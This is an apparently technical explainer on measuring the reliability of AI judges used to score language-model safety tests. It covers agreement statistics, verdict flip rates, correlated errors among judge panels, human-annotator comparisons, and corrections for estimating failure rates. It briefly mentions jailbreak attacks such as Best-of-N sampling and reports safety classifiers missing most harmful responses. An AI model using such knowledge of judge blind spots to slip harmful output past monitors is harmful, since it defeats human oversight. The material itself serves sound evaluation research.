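Evaluators often report the share of responses that get the same label from two runs of one judge, or from a judge and a person. This share is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two raters who each use the same label 95% of the time. They would agree on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

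Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and −0.05 in the example.

The correction matters for risk estimates because failures are usually rare. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a research centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that judges accepted over 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of wrong ones. If a judge has a specificity of 96% and a sensitivity of 25%, and 5% of responses are failures, its labels will be right for 92% of responses ($0.95 \times 0.96 + 0.05 \times 0.25$). Passing every response would be right for 95%, and the judge's kappa is only 0.21.

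*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks. Over about 541,000 judgments, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction but starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with more than two raters and with missing labels, and it can count a three-point difference as worse than a one-point difference. By convention, an alpha of 0.8 is good agreement.

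For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between responses. With the response variance of 4 and judge variance of 1 from the earlier examples, it is 4/5, or 0.8. If the same judge scored more similar responses, with a variance of 0.25, it would be 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. A low value can therefore mean that the judge is noisy or that the responses barely differ.

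### How often a judge changes its verdict

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models as judges, three times each with identical instructions. On SummaC, the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source. On MT-Bench, it chooses the better of two conversations or declares a tie. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

| Judge | Between its own runs, SummaC | Between its own runs, MT-Bench | With people, MT-Bench |
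|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 | 0.239 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.628 | 0.507 | 0.385 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.788 | 0.563 | 0.426 |

Even Qwen3, the most repeatable of the three, gave the same MT-Bench verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* used more runs. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini each compared two responses to 29 questions, 50 times per question. The flip rate, which is the share of runs that don't give the most common verdict, averaged 13.6% but varied widely between questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while each judge had flip rates above 20% on eight of the 29 questions. The test was hard because the responses were close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The order of the two responses also varied at random between runs, which may have caused some of the flips.

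A flip rate understates how often a rerun would change the result. If a judge gives one verdict 86% of the time and the opposite verdict 14% of the time, two runs will disagree 24% of the time ($2 \times 0.86 \times 0.14$).

Setting the temperature to 0 helped but didn't make the judges fully repeatable. GPT-4o mini's average flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8%, and GPT-4.1 mini's fell from 13.9% to 7.9%. One question still had a flip rate of 50%.

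The same problem affects real safety tests. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, the open-source evaluation code of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The code called its judge without setting a temperature, so the provider used its default of 1. On the least stable items, 20 identical runs split about evenly between pass and fail. At temperature 0, with the software restricted to the most probable token, the verdict still changed on one or two of seven borderline items. Temperature 0 therefore doesn't guarantee a reproducible verdict, though seven items chosen for being borderline can't show how common such changes are.

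Judges are much more reliable on some tasks. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, nine of twelve judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. Depending on the judge, 38% to 100% of the variance between runs came from the chosen temperature of 0.7.

A repeatable verdict isn't necessarily more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured the balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of three judges on SummaC. Qwen3 scored 79.4% with a single run, 80.6% with a majority vote of three runs, and 79.2% without random sampling. They conclude that turning off sampling hurts accuracy, but for all three judges the loss was no larger than the normal variation between runs. Majority voting produced a clearer gain of 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points.

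### How many runs a verdict needs

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Three runs were enough for a 90% match on average, and 11 for 95%. The 15 questions with flip rates of at least 10% needed 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 runs weren't enough for 95%. The paper recommends at least 10 runs at temperature 0, with 20 for published results and 50 for important decisions such as whether to release a model.

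These numbers apply to an evaluator who needs the right verdict on each response. An evaluator who needs only an average over many responses can still use the budget formula in the previous section, and one or two runs per response are often enough.

A majority vote can also hide a borderline response. If a judge has a 0.4 probability of flagging a response on each run, a majority of 11 runs will flag it only about 25% of the time. The evaluator should therefore record the count, such as "4 of 11", along with the verdict.

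### Accuracy against human labels

Schwinn and colleagues (2026) report the most pessimistic evidence in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They sent 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark to four open models, both directly and with several kinds of attack meant to get past the models' refusals. People then rated responses from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted ratings of 3 or higher as harmful. This produced 6,642 labels, of which 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 harmless.

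The team compared these labels with the verdicts of four safety judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard 3. The main comparison used a balanced set of 2,746 responses, on which guessing would be right half the time. The judges' accuracy was often close to 50%. On responses to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so choosing a different threshold would not have helped much.

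Agreement between the judges did not guarantee accuracy either. For several requests, the four judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. When three judges got a response wrong, the fourth usually did too. In one case, the fourth judge was right on only 17% of such responses.

However, these figures don't describe how judges perform on ordinary responses. To save money, the team first ran another judge, StrongREJECT, and asked people to label only the responses it flagged. StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless response in the data, and the plain refusals that any judge can recognize were mostly missing. Suppose a judge is right about 900 plain refusals and 50 of 100 confusing responses. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but an audit of only the confusing responses would measure 50%. The design also can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed.

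Some of the errors may also come from different definitions of harm. The human labellers counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the instructions wouldn't work. A judge whose rubric requires usable instructions would label such responses differently even if it applied its rubric correctly.

The audit is still relevant to repeated sampling because false alarms accumulate as the number of responses grows. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the audit, draws up to 10,000 responses per request and selects the one a judge rates most harmful. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

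A June 2026 comparison tested judges against the majority vote of human labellers on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set. A classifier trained to detect harm caught 97% of the harmful responses (a sensitivity of 0.97), and 84% of the responses it flagged were harmful. For three general chat models used as judges, 81% to 94% of flagged responses were harmful, but sensitivity ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. Switching from one of these chat models to another could change the measured failure rate about tenfold.

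Elsewhere, judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. On MT-Bench, Qwen3's alpha with people was 0.426, and the alpha between people was 0.478. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) compared model and human reviews of 1,404 papers submitted to machine learning conferences. Individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as the human reviewers' scores agreed with each other.

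The choice of labelers matters. In SummEval, a set of rated summaries that Haldar and Hockenmaier also used, experts agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.798 on factual consistency, but only 0.398 on relevance. Agreement between experts and crowdworkers never exceeded 0.247. A judge that matches crowdworkers might therefore be a poor substitute for experts. Evaluating medical advice requires labels from people with medical training.

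### Noise, bias and the limits of averaging

Running a judge repeatedly and averaging its scores removes only the errors that vary between runs. If a judge's scores are off by $b$ on average and have a variance of $\sigma_J^2$ between runs, the mean squared error of an average over $m$ runs is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{m}$$

*LLM Judges as Raters* states that "replication sharpens a biased estimate." Suppose a judge scores a certain kind of dangerous advice 2 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between runs. The typical error, the square root of this formula, is 2.24 points with one run and 2.00 points with 100 runs. The extra runs make the score look very precise, but it is still about 2 points too low.

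Majority voting can make a judge's bias worse. If a judge flags a harmful response on only 30% of runs, a majority vote flags it 22% of the time with three runs and 8% of the time with 11 runs.

Lowering the temperature doesn't remove bias either. When *LLM Judges as Raters* compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7, the judges' average harshness changed by no more than 9 points on a 1,000-point scale.

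Formatting and length are common sources of bias. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five judges and measured a style bias of 0.10 to 0.76, where 0 means no bias. The bias mostly favoured responses with headings and lists over plain prose. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones. Changes to the judging procedure raised Claude's agreement with the reference labels by up to 11.5 percentage points. These tests measured which response a judge preferred, so an evaluator should check whether formatting also changes harm scores.

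A long rubric can make a judge too lenient. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues) describes a response that tells a user to try giving a 10-year-old melatonin for a few weeks, without suggesting that they ask a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked the response against a single rule on regulated advice, but found none when it checked the response against a long list that included this rule. In every model tested, such inconsistencies became more common as the list grew, and nearly all of them erred towards leniency. Prompting the judge to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but clearer rules and further training did. An evaluator with a long rubric should therefore try checking the most important rules one at a time.

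### Why a panel of judges can share its errors

A panel of judges, like the rotation described earlier, can't cancel out biases that all its members share. Models with similar training data, instructions or designs may share many biases.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one implied the other, contradicted it, or did neither. A verdict counted as an error if it differed from the most common answer of 100 people. If $J$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

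$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\bar\phi}$$

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) \approx 2.18$ independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this above 2.6 ($1/0.391$).

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But finding the best judge requires human labels, so a panel may still be safer than a judge picked at random. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 99.99%. Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous even to people, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

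Mueller found a similar pattern in peer review. Eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and they missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. None of six remedies, including a more diverse panel, both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

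Judges built in different ways can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with specialized decision models and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper couldn't determine the cause. Possible causes include judges reading rubrics too literally or avoiding the highest scores, and human raters following conventions that the rubric doesn't state.

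One solution is to give less weight to judges that tend to err together. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* describes a method that estimates each judge's reliability and the links between judges from their past verdicts, without human labels. Modelling these links matters because an aggregation method that assumes judges are independent can be wrong with high confidence, as Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan explain in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*.

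With ten judges, the best version of the method had an accuracy of 0.912 on whether a retrieved text was relevant, compared with 0.820 for a vote weighted by each judge's estimated reliability. It was also more accurate than the weighted vote at detecting toxic text (0.792 compared with 0.694) and assessing summaries (0.806 compared with 0.737). These gains are substantial, but the method learns only from patterns in the judges' verdicts, so if every judge makes the same mistake on a certain kind of response, the mistake looks the same as a correct unanimous decision.

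The same limit applies to monitoring a judge over time. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommends running at least two models and comparing their scores, partly to detect worsening evaluations without immediate human review. This will detect a problem that affects one judge but not one that affects both, so the evaluator still needs to have people check some responses on which the judges agree.

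### Ranking individual verdicts by risk

An evaluator who can afford to have people review only some verdicts needs to know which ones are most likely to be wrong. The obvious choice is those on which the judges disagree, but that leaves out their shared errors. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, propose a score called SCUR that uses more than the vote and needs no human labels. It works as follows:

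1. Record the probability that each judge assigns to its possible verdicts. Where possible, repeat this with the responses in the opposite order and with other versions of the rubric.
2. Fit a statistical model that separates the effects of the item, the judge and the conditions. Use it to predict each judge's probability from the other judges' answers.
3. Compute three warning signs: how undecided the panel is overall, how uncertain each judge is or how far it departs from its prediction, and how much the changed conditions affect the result.
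4. Convert each sign into a percentile $z$ by comparing it with a reference set, and combine them:

$$\text{SCUR} = 1 - \left[(1-z_U)(1-z_C)(1-z_S)\right]^{1/3}$$

In one example, four of five judges preferred the response that people had rated worse. The three percentiles were 0.983, 0.967 and 0.833, which gives a SCUR of 0.955. In another, the judges unanimously reached the wrong verdict. That verdict was among the most sensitive to changed conditions, which raised its SCUR to 0.967 even though the panel wasn't especially undecided.

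The next table gives the panel's error rate on five benchmarks, first for all verdicts and then for the half that each method ranks as less risky. The vote method ranks verdicts using only how evenly the judges split.

| Benchmark | All verdicts | Safer half by vote | Safer half by SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 25.2% | 19.5% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 12.9% | 7.9% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
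| LLMBar | 37.1% | 31.1% | 23.8% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 19.7% | 16.0% |

SCUR also ranked errors better than the other methods on verdicts where at least 80% of judges agreed. But its average AUROC was only 0.70, compared with 0.67 for the best alternative, and nearly a fifth of the "safer" Chatbot Arena verdicts were wrong. The results for LLMBar and LLMEval² come from only 83 and 40 test items per trial, respectively. SCUR requires the probabilities of the judges' verdicts, which many providers don't reveal. An evaluator could estimate them from repeated runs, but Ba and colleagues didn't test this.

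SCUR is therefore useful for deciding what people should review first. It doesn't give the probability that a verdict is wrong, and a low score doesn't make a verdict safe to accept when all the judges share a bias.

### Can the judge replace a human annotator?

Since people also disagree, demanding perfect agreement with human labels would be unreasonable. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead ask whether a judge matches a group of people as well as one of its own members does. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 responses:

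1. Leave out one annotator. For each response, check whether the judge or the omitted annotator is closer to the remaining annotators.
2. Compute the share of responses on which the judge is at least as close, and the share on which the omitted annotator is at least as close. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance ε from the annotator's share, because human labels cost more. Use a t-test to check whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the result.
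4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

For example, suppose out of 60 responses, the judge is closer on 9, the omitted annotator is closer on 6, and they tie on 45. The judge's share is 54/60, or 0.90, and the annotator's is 51/60, or 0.85. The judge's advantage is significant before the correction with an allowance of 0.1 ($p \approx 0.01$), but not without an allowance. The evaluator should therefore choose the allowance before seeing the results.

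Calderon and colleagues tried six models as judges on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt. This suggests that a suitable judge often exists, but any given judge may still fail.

The basic test can badly mislead when failures are rare. Suppose three annotators agree that 2 of 100 responses are dangerous and 98 are fine. A judge that never flags anything ties with each annotator on 98 responses and loses on 2. The judge therefore matches or beats each annotator on a 0.98 share of responses, while each annotator matches or beats the judge on all of them, so the judge easily passes with an allowance of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, and an evaluator looking for rare harms should use it or add more failures to the test set.

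*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from the same research group, uses chance-corrected agreement. Its test repeatedly draws a random sample of responses and three human labels for each, replaces one label with the judge's, and computes Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if the test shows, at the 5% significance level, that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. In the example with two dangerous responses, replacing one person with the judge that never flags anything would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.5, far more than the test allows.

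AltRA-Test also works when different people label different responses, and about 100 responses are often enough. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%), or in 95 (47%) when each used its best prompt. The task affected the results most, so a pass on one task is weak evidence about another. They recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, since below that there is little shared human judgment to match.

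### A checking procedure

An evaluator can check a judge in four steps before using its scores to estimate risk:

1. **Rerun.** Have the judge score about 100 responses five times each, in separate requests, with the settings of the main test. Measure the judge noise, and note which responses fall on both sides of the failure threshold.
2. **Reorder.** If the judge compares two responses, swap them. If it scores one response against several criteria, change the order of the criteria and try scoring each one separately.
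3. **Reword.** Write a second version of the rubric with the same meaning, and give the judge copies of some responses with the formatting removed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a reworded prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these changes may be noise, so compare averages over several runs.
4. **Compare with people.** Have at least three qualified people label responses independently, without seeing the judge's scores. Report sensitivity, specificity and a chance-corrected measure of agreement, and run an alternative annotator test.

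The labelled responses should come from the same model, kinds of prompt and settings as the main test. They should include responses the judge passed as well as those it flagged, because labelling only flagged responses can't reveal failures the judge missed. If failures are rare, the evaluator can label a larger share of the flagged responses, as long as the evaluator samples both groups at random and records how many responses each sample represents.

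The number of labelled failures limits how precisely the evaluator can measure sensitivity. If a judge catches 80% of failures, a random sample of 100 failures gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and a sample of 10 gives about 25. If 5% of responses are failures, a random sample of 100 responses would contain only about five. Five failures may be enough to reveal a very poor judge, but they are too few to show that a judge is good.

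The evaluator should repeat the check whenever the judge model, its settings or the rubric changes. The check is also worth repeating when the tested model changes, because Schwinn and colleagues found that the same judge's accuracy varied depending on which model wrote the responses.

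## Turning flagged responses into a failure rate

If a judge flags 60 of 1,000 responses, the simplest estimate of the failure rate is 6%. This estimate can be wrong because another 1,000 responses would contain a different number of failures, and because the judge flags some acceptable responses and misses some failures. Drawing more responses reduces only the first error. To correct the second, the evaluator needs human labels.

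### Intervals for a single prompt

Suppose for now that the judge makes no errors. If the evaluator sends one prompt many times, in separate requests with fixed settings, each response is an independent trial with the same probability of failure $p$. The number of failures $x$ in $N$ responses then has a binomial distribution:

$$P(x) = \binom{N}{x} p^x (1-p)^{N-x}$$

The natural estimate of $p$ is $x/N$, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. Six failures in 100 responses give an estimate of 6% and a standard error of 2.4 percentage points.

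The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly when there are few failures. For one failure in 100 responses, it runs from −1.0% to 3.0%, so its lower end is impossible and its upper end is too low. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval avoids both problems. If $x$ is the observed number of failures, the lower end is the failure rate at which $x$ or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which $x$ or fewer would have that probability. One failure in 100 responses gives an interval of 0.03% to 5.4%, and six give 2.2% to 12.6%.

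If there are no failures at all, the upper bound is easy to calculate. The chance of seeing none in $N$ responses is $(1-p)^N$, and setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

After 100 responses without a failure, the evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. After 1,000, the bound is 0.3%. (The two-sided exact interval for 100 responses ends at 3.6%, because it allows only 2.5% for this tail.)

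The bound is higher if the judge misses failures. With a sensitivity of 0.2 and no flags, the bound is about $3/(0.2N)$, or 1.5% for 1,000 responses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that zero flags from such a judge can't bound the true rate without human labels. That is correct if nobody has measured the judge's sensitivity on individual responses. The study had measured only how many failure patterns its judge caught.

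These formulas also require independent responses. As explained earlier, stored copies aren't independent, and neither are responses collected by sampling each of many prompts several times. Temporary server problems could also make responses dependent.

### A stress test with 100 responses per prompt

Keita Broadwater applied the binomial model to four language models in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, published in February 2026. The test used 90 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH, covering 18 risk categories. In a first round with three responses per prompt at temperature 0, GPT-OSS 20B averaged a safety score of 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma 3N E4B averaged 0.978. In a second round with 100 responses per prompt at the same temperature, GPT-OSS failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 19.5%.

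The difference between the models depends on what counts as a failure:

| Definition of failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful content, no explicit refusal or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of Gemma's failures were responses without an explicit refusal. The rubric counts these as failures even if they only suggest a safe alternative. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish.

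Broadwater concludes that testing with few responses hides differences in reliability. But the number of responses can't explain why the first round looked so much safer. An average over three responses per prompt is less precise than one over 100, but it isn't systematically lower or higher. Each failed response loses at least half a point in the first round's scoring, so a score of 0.978 means a failure rate of at most 4.4%, far below 19.5%. The scoring probably differed between the two rounds. The second round's comparison between the models is more trustworthy, since the same judge scored both on the same prompts.

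Multiplying a failure rate by the number of requests gives the expected number of failures. For Gemma, that is about 19,500 per 100,000 requests, but only if the requests resemble the test prompts. Broadwater chose those prompts for their risk, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures.

Broadwater also found that estimates averaged over many prompts changed little after 20 to 50 responses per prompt. For a single prompt with a failure rate of 5%, however, 50 responses still leave a standard error of 3.1 percentage points.

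### Correcting for the judge's errors

Let $F$ be the share of responses that the judge flags, and let $Se$ and $Sp$ be its sensitivity and specificity. Each flagged response is either a failure or an acceptable response that the judge flagged by mistake.

$$F = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the true failure rate:

$$p = \frac{F + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 6% of responses. The corrected rate is $(0.06 + 0.97 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.97 - 1) = 0.03/0.87$, or 3.4%. Out of 1,000 responses, about 34 are failures, and the judge flags 31 of them. It also flags 29 of the 966 acceptable responses, so about half of the 60 flags are false.

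With this judge, the raw share of flagged responses overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below 23%. Above 23%, it understates the failure rate because there are more failures for the judge to miss and fewer acceptable responses for it to flag by mistake.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested the correction in simulations in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Their judge flagged 70% of incorrect responses and passed 90% of correct ones. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true accuracies, and each simulation had 1,000 responses to evaluate and 200 with human labels. The 95% interval around the uncorrected share almost never contained the true value, except at a few accuracies where the two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected interval contained the true value about 95% of the time at every accuracy tested.

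### How the calibration set widens the interval

The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which adds uncertainty. If the set has $N_1$ failures and $N_0$ acceptable responses, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{F(1-F)}{N} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{N_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{N_1}}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}$$

The first term comes from the test responses, and the other two come from the calibration set. The table applies the formula to the example above, with 1,000 test responses and a corrected rate of 3.4%.

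| Labelled acceptable responses | Labelled failures | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity known exactly | Sensitivity known exactly | 1.8% to 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.4% to 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.3% to 5.6% |
| 100 | 100 | 0% to 7.5% |

When failures are rare, the number of labelled acceptable responses matters most. If specificity is measured as 97 out of 100, the true value could easily be 94% or 99%. At 94%, false flags alone would account for nearly all of the 6%. Judging more test responses hardly helps. With 100 labels of each kind, even an unlimited number of them would only narrow the interval to 0–7.2%.

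Lee and colleagues recommend labelling about ten responses of each kind first, then using the results to divide the remaining labels. In the example, their rule would divide 200 labels into 179 acceptable responses and 21 failures, which narrows the interval to between 0.2% and 6.7%. The evaluator can only approximate this split, because they don't know which responses are failures until the responses have been labelled.

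Very small calibration sets can produce negative failure rates, which are impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on a set of films from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected failure rates were below zero. A corrected rate is negative when the judge flags a smaller share of responses than its estimated false-positive rate (1 − specificity). An evaluator can report a negative rate as 0, but the interval should still show the uncertainty in the estimate.

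If the test has several responses per prompt, the formula's first term is too small. The evaluator can instead use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a judge with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94, resampling whole papers. For repeated responses, the same procedure would be:

1. Draw $n$ prompts at random from the $n$ tested, allowing repeats, and keep all the responses to each one. Compute the flagged share.
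2. Draw a new sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions based on the calibration set.
3. Apply the correction.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile as the interval.

Step 2 fails if the judge made no errors on the calibration set, because every draw will then be 100%. Lee and colleagues' interval avoids this by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each group of labels.

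### Other ways to use the same labels

The evaluator could also ignore the judge and estimate the failure rate from a random sample of responses labeled by people. With 200 labels and a true failure rate of 3.4%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. Using those labels to correct the judge gives a standard error of about 1.4 points, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of responses, so the judge adds nothing in this example. If the judge's specificity were 0.99 instead of 0.97, the standard error of the corrected estimate would fall to 0.9 points and the judge would be worth using.

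Lee and colleagues made the same comparison for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses. Human labels alone gave more precise estimates than any corrected judge did. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough to be worth using.

Prediction-powered inference instead takes the judge's flagged share and subtracts the average difference between the judge's labels and the human labels. For example, if the judge flags 12 of 200 labelled responses and people find 7 failures, the judge's share is 2.5 points too high, so a flagged share of 6% becomes 3.5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples.

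However, prediction-powered inference requires the labelled responses to have the same failure rate as the test responses. Suppose the labelled set has 100 failures and 100 acceptable responses, and the judge flags 93 of the 200. The flagged rate is then 3.5 percentage points below the true failure rate, so prediction-powered inference would raise the test set's flagged rate from 6% to 9.5%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 3.4%, because it uses the judge's error rates on failures and on acceptable responses separately. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice when the labelled set is a random sample, and the Rogan–Gladen correction is better when the set has extra failures.

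When labels are scarce, the evaluator can also restrict the judge's error rates to ranges that the labelled data support. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does this while estimating the error rates and the failure rate together, which reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Making separate estimates for responses on which the judge was more and less confident reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when there were few labels.

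### When the judge is barely better than chance

The correction divides by $J = Se + Sp - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags failures and acceptable responses equally often. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies every error in the numerator.

For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.50 has a $J$ of 0.05. It flags 50% of responses if none are failures and 55% if all of them are. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share therefore shifts the corrected rate by 20 points. With 1,000 responses, the 95% interval would be about ±62 points, even if the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly. At a $J$ of 0, the flags contain no information about the failure rate.

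Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting $J$ with a confidence interval before relying on any corrected rate. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++, a weighted version of prediction-powered inference, performed better when $J$ was low, because it gives the judge less weight when its labels are poor predictors of the human labels. If the judge is useless, PPI++ uses only the human labels.

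### Why one calibration set may not serve two models

Labels are expensive, so it is tempting to measure a judge's errors on one model's responses and use them to correct another's. This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates for both. If the evaluator corrects model A's rate with error rates measured on model B, the result is off by

$$\frac{p_A\,(Se_A - Se_B) - (1 - p_A)(Sp_A - Sp_B)}{J_B}$$

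Suppose that both models fail 3% of the time and that the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.97 for B and 0.94 for A, perhaps because A's style triggers false flags. The judge flags 8.5% of A's responses. Correcting this with B's error rates gives an estimated failure rate of 6.3%, so A appears to fail about twice as often as B.

This problem can occur even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. The judge still flags 46% of one system's responses and 60% of the other's, because its errors are mostly missed failures for the first system and mostly false alarms for the second.

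Fiedler found a severe case in real data. Two judges assessed answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. But one judge, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. The table gives the estimates of Gemma's lead from Mistral Large's labels.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
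|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made the wrong answer much worse, and the true value fell well outside its interval. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ clearly got the direction right, though it overestimated the lead.

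In mathematics, where the models were almost equally accurate, the two values of $J$ didn't differ significantly. With both judges, the shared correction still led to the wrong conclusion that Qwen was better. A nonsignificant difference in $J$ is therefore not enough to justify sharing a calibration set, especially when the models are close in accuracy.

Fiedler recommends stating whether the results are corrected, whether the models share a calibration set, and what the intervals account for. A comparison should also include the difference in $J$ between the models, with its own interval. If $J$ is low or the difference is large, the evaluator should make a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever method gives the most convenient result.

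### Why "at least one flag" is fragile

Many safety tests count a prompt as failed if the judge flags any of its $k$ responses. If the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of acceptable responses, independently of each other, a prompt that never fails will still be flagged at least once with probability

$$1 - (1-f)^k$$

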